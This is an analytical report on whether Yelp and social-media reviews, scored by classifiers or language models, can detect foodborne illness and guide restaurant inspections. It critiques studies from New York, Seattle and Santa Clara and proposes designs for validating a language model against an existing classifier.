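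The comparison assumes that restaurants with equal inspection scores are equally likely to make people ill. Altenburger and Ho argue that customers are unlikely to judge food safety better than inspectors, because customers see only the dining room. That is a good argument about cleanliness but a weaker one about illness, since a diner who gets sick after a meal has information the inspector lacks. Some of the extra complaints could therefore be correct, though prejudice is still a likely part of the explanation, given the language in some reviews.

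Such a bias is difficult to remove with statistics. In *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, Altenburger and Ho tested a method that includes cuisine as a separate factor in a model and then averages out its effect when making predictions. The method can fail when the cuisine groups differ too much in other ways. For example, if "dim sum" appears only in reviews of Chinese restaurants, the data can't show what the phrase would predict at an Italian one.

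### New York's near-zero correlation

In October 2025, Shaveet and colleagues compared Yelp reviews and inspections across New York's census tracts, small areas used for counting the population. Columbia's attention network estimated the probability that each 2023 review described foodborne illness. The researchers discarded reviews that scored below 0.05, averaged the remaining scores within each tract, and compared that average with the tract's average inspection score. As in Seattle, a higher inspection score in New York means a worse result.

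Across 725 tracts, the correlation was 0.03 (p = 0.36). Among the five boroughs, it was highest in Staten Island, at 0.22, but with only 43 tracts this could easily be chance. The average review score also did not differ significantly between tracts with one or two C-graded restaurants and tracts with five or more.

With 725 tracts, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.04 to 0.10. The study therefore gives good evidence that these two averages are nearly unrelated, but much less evidence about whether restaurants with illness reports have worse kitchens, because both averages leave out most of the relevant information.

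The review average doesn't measure the number of illness reports. Suppose one tract has four reviews that each score 0.9, and another has the same four plus 16 that score 0.1. Both have four likely illness reports, but their averages are 0.90 and 0.26. A third tract with 40 reviews at 0.9 would have the same average as the first, even though it has ten times as many likely reports and would concern a health department most.

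The 0.05 threshold makes this worse. If the network's probabilities are accurate, 94 out of 100 reviews that score 0.06 do not describe foodborne illness, yet each counts as much in the average as a review that scores 0.99. In their 2024 study of seasonal patterns, Shaveet and colleagues treated only reviews that scored above 0.5 as likely illness reports. A better measure would be the share of each restaurant's reviews that score above 0.5.

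Inspection averages similarly hide single restaurants. If 19 restaurants in a tract have 12 points each and one has 50, the average is 13.9, so the restaurant a health department would want to find raises it by only 1.9 points. The study also combined a whole year of data, so a review from November could be paired with an inspection from February. Shaveet and colleagues acknowledge these problems of place and timing. They plan to compare individual restaurants and check whether high review scores come before bad inspections.

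The seasonal study averaged the review scores and also counted the reviews above 0.5 on each day. The average score varied somewhat by season, but not quite enough to be statistically significant (p = 0.06). Temperatures did not differ significantly between days with many reviews above 0.5 and days with few (p = 0.57), so averaging is not the only possible explanation for a null result. A count may reveal little if it combines winter norovirus with bacterial infections that peak in summer.

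### A weak signal at individual restaurants

In *Consumer Reviews and Regulation*, Farronato and Zervas (2024) had already compared Yelp reviews with inspections of individual New York restaurants. They linked each initial inspection between 2010 and 2016 to the reviews from the three months before it. They predicted each of the 20 most common violations separately rather than the total score.

The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen inspection with the violation than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the results ranged from 0.51 to 0.68. Compared with the letter grade on the restaurant's door, reviews raised the AUC by 0.13 for hot food that was not hot enough, 0.10 for contaminated food and 0.08 for live roaches. They added almost nothing for violations that customers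 can't see, such as improper use of pesticides.

Words such as "sick", "nauseous" and "poison" became more common in negative reviews before inspectors found food at unsafe temperatures. This is the best evidence in these studies that illness reports and inspections sometimes identify the same problem, since bacteria multiply in cold food kept too warm and hot food kept too cool. Some other signals are harder to interpret. The words most closely associated with contaminated food included "racist", "bouncer" and "gratuity", which may reflect the type of venue more than the conditions in its kitchen.

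The method also can't help with restaurants that have no recent reviews, about 40% of them in 2016. Zervas described reviews and inspections as complements when the study appeared in *Marketing Science* in 2026, according to INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026). That fits the evidence, though even the best AUC is too low to justify closing a restaurant or skipping an inspection.

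### Reviews that reorder the inspection queue

In *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (October 2026), Bhat, Zhu and Gupta tested a system that moves a restaurant up the inspection queue as soon as a worrying review appears. They simulated it with records from Santa Clara County, California, where inspectors score restaurants out of 100 and higher scores are better. A prompted language model labels each Google or Yelp review as a safety risk or not relevant. Safety risks include pests, undercooked food and dirty surfaces, as well as reports of illness.

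The system calculates a restaurant's risk *t* days after its last inspection:

risk = (100 − last score) × e^(−0.01*t*) + review boost

The first part falls by half about every 69 days, so an old bad score gradually loses importance. The review boost adds up 10 × confidence × severity × weight for every safety review since the last inspection. Confidence is the language model's own estimate, from 0 to 1. Severity comes from a fixed table that gives illness a 9 and mould a 6. The weight discounts single reviews:

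- A lone review normally has a weight of 0.3.
- A lone review has a weight of 0.6 if its confidence is at least 0.95 and its severity at least 8.
- Reviews have full weight if there are two or more, or if the restaurant's last score was below 90.

Suppose a restaurant scored 95 at an inspection 60 days ago. Its history contributes only 2.7 points. One review reporting food poisoning, with a confidence of 0.9, adds 24 points. A second identical review removes the discount applied to a single review and raises the total boost from reviews to 162 points.

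Discounting single reviews is sensible because one person may be mistaken or lying, but this rule doesn't require the two reviews to agree. A roach in March and undercooked chicken in June count as corroboration, as do two reports from a couple who shared every meal that week. A single review that describes six friends falling ill is still discounted. New York's pilot looked for multiple people, separate households and similar times of onset, which is a much better test for an outbreak. Unlike FINDER's scores, the boost isn't adjusted for the number of customers, so a busy restaurant will accumulate more points than a quiet one with the same rate of problems.

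### Seven of eight closures

Bhat and colleagues tested the system on eight restaurants that the county had closed because of vermin, along with a small comparison group, mostly chosen for inspection scores above 95.

| Rule | Closures flagged | Comparison restaurants flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection history only | 0 of 8 | Not reported | Not applicable |
| Any single review at full weight | 7 of 8 | 3 | 0.70 |
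| Single reviews discounted | 7 of 8 | 2 | 0.78 |

The flags came an average of 117 days before the closures. In four cases the system flagged the restaurant on the day a review appeared. The eighth restaurant had no reviews in the dataset after its last inspection, so the system had no basis for flagging it.

Precision rose from 0.70 to 0.78 because of one fewer false flag, with 7 of 9 flags correct instead of 7 of 10. The closures also show little about the discount, because seven of the eight restaurants had last scores below 90 and were exempt from it. According to the paper, two of these seven had to wait for a second review, although under its own rule their first reviews should have had full weight.

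Those low scores also undermine the paper's main argument, that inspection history could not have identified these restaurants. A rule prioritising every restaurant with a last score below 90 would have picked seven of the eight, including the one not identified from reviews. It would have picked them on the day of their last inspection, before any of the reviews that count towards the boost. The rule covers 36% of the county's facilities, so it would have picked about three of the eight by chance.

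The zero in the first row is hard to explain. The system flags restaurants in the top 30% of risk scores. The restaurant with the lowest last inspection score, 72, would still have had about 13 risk points from its history when it closed 79 days later. Only 36% of facilities had last inspection scores below 90, so this restaurant should probably have ranked in the top 30% for risk.

As in Seattle, the comparison leaves out the ordinary majority of restaurants, since it sets closed ones against mostly excellent ones. Closures also make up more than half of the test. The system flagged two of the six restaurants that stayed open. At that rate, if ten restaurants in a thousand were heading for closure, it would flag about nine of them along with 330 others, and its precision would be under 3%. Six restaurants are too few for a reliable estimate, but the 0.78 is also based only on them.

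Some flagged restaurants may have fixed a real problem before an inspector arrived. Bhat and colleagues note that one of the two false flags fits this pattern, since the restaurant's score later rose from 84 to 100. They therefore describe the 0.78 as agreement with closures rather than proven precision.

The paper also reports other limits. The researchers checked the language model on just 30 reviews, where it caught 16 of 17 safety risks and wrongly flagged two of the other 13 reviews. With so few examples, the true share of safety risks it catches could plausibly be as low as 71%. They used the same eight closures to choose the size of the review boost and the discounting rules and to test them. They also found and corrected an error that had let the system count reviews from before the last inspection. The error had inflated one lead time from 209 to 309 days and credited the system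 with an eighth closure.

All eight closures were for vermin, which is the study's biggest limitation for illness surveillance. In one case, the system flagged a restaurant because a reviewer became ill after eating undercooked chicken, and the county closed it for vermin 126 days later. The study counts this as a success, but the closure doesn't confirm the illness or the undercooked chicken, and the infestation may have begun after the system flagged the restaurant.

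### "69 days faster" than what?

The paper also reports that, in 7,953 routine inspections, its system found major violations 69 days sooner than inspecting restaurants in order of their last visit. This result does not depend on reviews or language models, because it uses only the first part of the formula.

| Method | Facilities inspected | Major violations caught | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
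| In order of last visit | 100% | 89.7% | 329.7 days |
| Last score below 90 | 36% | 65.0% | 312.3 days |
| History formula | 30% | 49.0% | 260.7 days |

The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the formula's covers only the 49.0% of violations it caught, while the standard order's covers 89.7%. The violations the formula missed don't count against its speed. If inspectors later found another 40.7% of violations after an average of 413 days, the formula's 69-day advantage would disappear.

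The formula itself may also shorten the time to detection. It lowers a restaurant's estimated risk as time passes since the last inspection, so it ranks recently inspected restaurants higher. If the paper measures time to detection from the last inspection, as the 330-day average suggests, choosing those restaurants would shorten it even if their kitchens were no worse. Bhat and colleagues found that this decay accounted for nearly all of the gain.

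A fairer test would give each method the same number of inspections and compare how many violations it found by a given date. In a rough comparison using the existing figures, the formula caught 1.6% of the violations for every 1% of facilities inspected, and the simple rule of inspecting facilities scoring below 90 caught 1.8%.

### What an inspector can confirm

An inspector who follows up an illness report can check whether conditions in the kitchen make it plausible. Finding chicken at an unsafe temperature or a cook working while ill supports a report of food poisoning, and gives the department something to correct whether or not the report was true. Oldroyd and colleagues cite British research that found an association between low hygiene ratings from inspections and contaminated food samples.

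But inspection scores are a noisy measure even of hygiene. Schomberg and colleagues note that inspections cover less than 1% of the time a restaurant is open. In New York, Farronato and Zervas found that only 41% of restaurants with an A kept it at their next initial inspection. Among all restaurants, 36% got an A at an initial inspection, so already having one made little difference.

The score also depends on the inspector. In New York, unusually many restaurants received exactly 13 points, the most allowed for an A, which suggests that inspectors sometimes avoid giving the point that would lower the grade. Who inspected a restaurant explained more of the variation in scores than the restaurant's characteristics did. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, examined how results can also depend on when a visit falls in the inspector's day and what the inspector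 found at the previous establishment. Even a complete and accurate list of restaurants that made people ill would therefore not fully match inspection scores.

A single inspection is weak evidence of whether a restaurant caused an illness, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a department thinks there is a 30% chance that a restaurant caused a reported illness. Suppose also that inspectors find a serious violation at half of the restaurants that made someone ill and at a quarter of the others. Finding a violation would raise the chance to 46% and finding none would lower it to 22%, so neither result would justify closing the case.

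An inspection can't show whether the reviewer was ill, what else they ate that week, or whether anyone at another table had the same symptoms, so inspection results are poor labels for training a program to find illness reports. If the problem has passed by the time the inspector arrives, a true report will be labeled "clean" and the program will be trained to ignore it.

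## What validation health departments required and what a language model would need

Inspections can't confirm most illness reports, so health departments needed other reasons to trust the software. They required little validation in advance, and none of the main published accounts from New York, Chicago, St. Louis or Las Vegas mentions a minimum precision or recall that the software had to reach. Departments relied on checks made after the software flagged a possible case. In most programs a person read the text, and an interview, a complaint form or an inspection came before any action against a restaurant.

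That was reasonable while the software only added to existing complaint systems. A missed review left the department no worse off than before, and a false flag usually wasted a few minutes. A language model that replaces a working classifier needs stronger evidence, because it may miss reports the classifier would have caught.

### Law, ethics and contracts

FINDER, Google's search-based system, is the clearest case of a formal ethics decision. According to Sadilek and colleagues, the review board at Harvard's school of public health classed the study as research that did not involve human subjects. FINDER used only anonymous, aggregated data. The report on New York's Yelp pilot mentions no ethics review, but health departments don't normally need one for routine surveillance.

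Data agreements mattered more for New York, which depended on Yelp's private feed, than for the Twitter projects, which used an open interface.

NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the city's public register of algorithmic tools, lists Columbia University's role in the New York health department's software as a "no-cost engagement". Professors and doctoral students maintain the classifier, and a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation helped to pay for the project until 2021. The register doesn't mention any requirements for how accurate the software must be or how quickly the supplier must repair it, which a paid contract could have specified.

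### New York's data stopped in January 2025

According to the same register entry, the health department had received no data for the tool since 31 January 2025, and Columbia and the department had been "unable to resolve the issue without additional resources". The gap had lasted about 14 months when the city published the register in March 2026.

This qualifies the October 2025 paper by Shaveet and colleagues, which described daily retrieval of reviews in the present tense. Columbia may still have been collecting and scoring reviews, but nothing was reaching the epidemiologists, so New York had no working Yelp warning system that autumn. The register doesn't record what broke or whether Yelp, Columbia or the city was at fault, and it still lists the tool's frequency of use as "daily".

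By then the department did have a language model, HELIX, which it began using in November 2025. HELIX is built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and is used to answer staff questions and draft text. The register entry for HELIX doesn't mention restaurant reviews. A better model could not have helped while the department wasn't receiving the reviews.

### Rules on government AI

New York's Local Law 35 of 2021 requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. The city lists a tool only if it meets three criteria:

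- It uses machine learning, predictive analytics or a similar method.
- It makes or assists decisions about policies and how to carry them out.
- Those decisions materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or interests.

The 2026 register, which the law requires, lists 86 tools from 19 agencies. The health department has 17, more than any other agency. The Yelp entry describes the tool's purpose, data, vendor and degree of autonomy but doesn't give its precision or recall, so the public can't tell from the register how well the tool works.

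The register may also be incomplete. City & State (2026) reported that critics call it imperfect. The state comptroller reached a similar conclusion in a follow-up audit, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some of its risk assessments were voluntary. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June 2026. It must evaluate the risks of city tools and take complaints from the public. City Hall said over the summer that the budget included six positions for the office, but had announced nothing further by September.

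Federal rules on agencies' use of AI would apply to the CDC or the FDA but not to a city health department. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which told federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. They also had to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their likely effects and keep monitoring them. A system counted as high-impact if its output was a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. A program that only chooses complaints for an epidemiologist to read might not count as high-impact.

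Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government bodies to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The UK Health Security Agency's study used a fixed collection of old reviews and informed no such decisions, so it probably needed no record. A live version that directed investigators to restaurants would probably need one.

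### What staff checked

The table lists the checks that the published accounts describe. The St. Louis accuracy figure comes from *Foodborne Event Detection Based on Social Media Mining*, the 2025 systematic review.

| Program | Check on the software | Check on each flag | Measure of missed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Yelp pilot, 2012 | An epidemiologist examined its output on earlier reviews | An epidemiologist read it and, in selected cases, the department sought an interview | None |
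| New York, retrained Yelp classifiers, 2017 | Epidemiologists labelled flagged reviews and 1,000 unflagged ones | Staff read it and messaged the reviewer | Estimate from the 1,000 unflagged reviews |
| New York, Twitter, 2016 | Not reported | An epidemiologist read it, and the department sent surveys | None reported |
| Chicago, Twitter, 2013 | Not reported | Staff read it and replied with a complaint form | None reported |
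| St. Louis, Twitter, 2015 | Accuracy of 66.4% | Staff read it and could reply with a complaint form | None reported |
| Las Vegas, nEmesis, 2015 | Researchers tested it on 10,000 labelled tweets | Inspectors visited without knowing which restaurant it had flagged | Recall on the test tweets only |
| Las Vegas and Chicago, FINDER, 2016 | Doctors and lay people rated searches | Inspectors visited without knowing about the flag | Recall on the rated searches only |

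Harrison and colleagues chose the most accurate of several classifiers for the department's Yelp pilot, but the comparison didn't establish that the classifier was good enough.

Only the tests of the retrained Yelp classifiers included a random sample of reviews the existing system had rejected, but the routine checks that followed covered only flagged reviews. Staff recorded whether each flagged review described foodborne illness, whether the illness happened in the past 30 days, whether several people were ill, and whether the incubation period fitted. Columbia used their answers to improve the classifier.

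That feedback can reveal a rise in false flags but not a fall in recall. If diners began to describe food poisoning in words the classifier didn't recognise, their reviews would score below the threshold and nobody would label them. Precision could stay the same while the program missed more reports each year.

### What the published guidelines ask for

The CDC's 2001 guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems set a broader standard, listing nine qualities: simplicity, flexibility, data quality, acceptability, sensitivity, predictive value positive (another name for precision), representativeness, timeliness and stability. They distinguish sensitivity to cases from the ability to detect outbreaks, and note that measuring sensitivity usually requires information from outside the system.

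New York's pilot provided figures for precision, timeliness and reviewers' willingness to give interviews, but none for sensitivity at either level. After January 2025, the program failed most obviously on stability, which includes whether a system is working when staff need it.

The CIFOR guidelines for outbreak response mainly cover what a department does after it receives a complaint. They recommend collecting the same details from everyone who complains and storing the complaints where staff can search them for a common exposure. New York did some of this by combining its Yelp reports with those from 311.

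CIFOR's performance measures also include the number of outbreaks found per 1,000 complaints. New York's figures for 2012 to 2017 give a rate of about 10 for complaints to 311 and 1.2 for complaints on Yelp. A language model could lower this rate by raising the number of complaints, so a department should also look at the total number of outbreaks found.

Both documents are guidance. Neither sets a recall that a program must reach before a department may use it.

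### Weak evidence across the field

The 2025 systematic review assessed 31 studies with PROBAST, a demanding checklist of 20 questions about bias in models that diagnose or predict disease. It rated none at low risk of bias for outcomes or analysis. For outcomes, meaning how researchers decided the right answer, it rated 21 studies at high risk and ten unclear. For analysis, it rated eight at high risk and 23 unclear.

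An unclear rating often means a paper left out necessary information, so it doesn't show that the analysis was wrong. The ratings are also coarse, since one unfavourable answer could make a whole category high-risk, and 24 of the 31 studies received the same rating for participants, predictors and outcomes. The nEmesis and FINDER papers were both rated high-risk on outcomes despite their blind inspections. The review also included studies that weren't trying to detect illness, such as one on Italian Facebook posts about food risks in pregnancy.

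The review therefore gives good evidence that reporting was poor, but its counts don't show how many of the programs worked. Comparing the programs is especially hard because only eight studies reported an F1 score.

Its last search, on 15 December 2024, found no study that used a large language model to detect foodborne illness on social media. However, the UK agency's 2024 benchmark had already included a Yelp illness task, which was easy to overlook among its 16 tasks.

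In August 2026 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, described exploratory work on a related task in *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential*. AI helped bring together scattered information about outbreaks faster than manual review could, but the centre considered human oversight essential before anyone used such tools in real surveillance.

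The Joint Research Centre's earlier work used official outbreak reports rather than restaurant reviews. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph extracted from the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News* (2025) combined several language models to extract facts from those reports. Experts had already identified the outbreaks in them, whereas a diner's review may be the first sign of an outbreak or may be unrelated to one. *The Digital Health Perspectives*, a July 2026 report from the centre, found that combining models made the extraction more reliable, but it still listed invented answers and privacy among the risks and described its tools as prototypes.

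### Running a language model silently

A department could test a language model without letting it affect decisions. The model and the existing classifier would both score every new review, but staff would act only on the classifier's flags. New York would first have to restore its data. Until then, it could run the model on stored reviews from before February 2025 and check the results against known outbreaks.

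Staff would label every review that either program flagged, without knowing which program had flagged it. Suppose a year of reviews gave these counts of real illness reports:

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model flags it | 1,600 | 200 |
| Language model rejects it | 100 | Unknown |

The language model caught 1,800 reports and the classifier 1,700. The total number of reports is the same for both programs, so it cancels out when the department compares their recall:

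model's recall ÷ classifier's recall = 1,800 ÷ 1,700 = 1.06

The model caught 6% more reports than the other program, and this difference doesn't depend on how many reports both missed. A department can therefore learn which program has better recall without reading the reviews that both rejected.

To find out whether either program is good, the health department needs to check some of the reviews that both reject. At the pilot's rate of about 7,500 reviews a week, the two programs would both reject roughly 387,000 in a year. If staff read a random 5,000 of them and found no illness reports, up to about 230 could plausibly remain among the rest. The model's recall would then be between 84% and 95%. At half a minute per review, reading the sample would take about 42 hours.

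The sample of rejected reviews has to be random. If staff searched for words like "vomit" instead, they would overlook unusually worded reports, which both programs are most likely to miss.

Complete silence would be wrong in a few cases. If someone labelling reviews reads about blurred vision and trouble swallowing after a meal, which could be botulism, they should report it immediately. The department can record these exceptions and still count the review as one the classifier missed.

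### Keeping the model fixed

The department should choose the model, prompt and threshold before the trial and keep them fixed until it ends. Changing only the prompt made a large difference in the UK study. If staff adjust the prompt whenever they notice a mistake, the results will come from a mixture of systems, none of which the department will use afterwards.

A department can easily keep a downloaded model unchanged for a whole trial. With a commercial service, it would need a dated version that the company promises to keep available for that long. It would also need to check that its agreement with Yelp allows it to send reviews to another company.

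Staff could also run the same few hundred labelled reviews through the system each week. A sudden change in the answers would suggest that the model or its settings had changed. This check can't detect changes in how diners write, so the department would have to keep sampling rejected reviews after the trial.

The same year of data could be used to measure the model's sensitivity to outbreaks by comparing confirmed outbreaks with earlier flags. The Las Vegas trial did not test this. If New York confirmed 30 restaurant outbreaks, about its annual number in the early 2010s, and the model had flagged six of them before the department knew, the model's measured sensitivity would be 20%. The true figure could plausibly be between 8% and 39%, so several cities would have to pool their results to get a precise estimate. The comparison would also leave out undetected outbreaks, which the software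 is meant to find.

### Sending inspectors to some flags and not others

A health department can test whether flagged restaurants have worse kitchens by repeating the blind, matched inspections of the nEmesis trial. It would not have to ignore any flags to do so.

It is harder to find out whether promptly inspecting flagged restaurants prevents illness. The department would have to choose some flagged restaurants at random for a prompt inspection, leave the other flagged restaurants on their usual schedule, and compare later illness in the two groups. Without random selection, staff would send inspectors to the most worrying restaurants, which might have more illness afterwards even if the inspections helped.

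Suppose 10% of flagged restaurants would receive another illness report within 30 days without a prompt inspection, and 5% would with one. A trial would need about 430 restaurants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The FINDER trials included inspections of only 132 flagged restaurants in total. A trial of the necessary size is feasible in a city as large as New York, where the old system identified about 1,700 illness reports a year, though many of the inspections would be extra work.

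Outbreaks are too rare to be the trial's main outcome. If one in 852 flagged restaurants went on to have an outbreak, in line with New York's past rate, and inspections halved that, the trial would need about 40,000 restaurants in each group. At 1,700 flags a year, enrolling them would take 47 years.

Later illness reports are a weaker measure because diners often blame the wrong restaurant. These mistakes should be about equally common in both groups, so they would make a real benefit harder to detect without favouring either group.

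### The cost of withholding

Leaving some flagged restaurants uninspected could let people get sick, and the trial would do more harm the better inspections work. In the example above, about 21 more restaurants would receive another report in the uninspected group than in the inspected group. If one sick diner in a hundred posts a review, those extra reports could represent around 2,000 illnesses. Most would be mild, but some people would need hospital treatment.

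That estimate compares the trial with a city that promptly inspects every flagged restaurant, which New York did not do. In the pilot, the department did not pursue most reports of a single illness. A trial could send inspectors to follow up on a random half of such reports and handle the rest as before, so nobody would lose an inspection they would otherwise have had.

The department should keep some flags out of the draw and always pursue them. These are reports of several people falling ill together, reports of symptoms that suggest botulism or scombroid poisoning, and second reports about the same restaurant. If a restaurant in the uninspected group later received such a report, staff would act on it at once and count it in the results. An independent committee could review the results halfway through and stop the trial if inspections were clearly preventing illness.

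Because a trial like this would deliberately vary how the department responds to a possible danger, it would probably need a full ethics review, even though FINDER did not. In New York it would probably also belong on the public register, because a trial that sends inspectors to restaurants meets the city's second criterion. A silent test arguably doesn't meet that criterion, since it doesn't assist any decision.

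Limiting the trial to reports of a single illness also limits what it can show. If inspections made no difference, the result would apply only to the weakest flags and would be no reason to ignore a review in which six friends fell ill. But a more sensitive model would produce more of these weak flags than any other kind, and a department has to decide whether they are worth an inspector's time.
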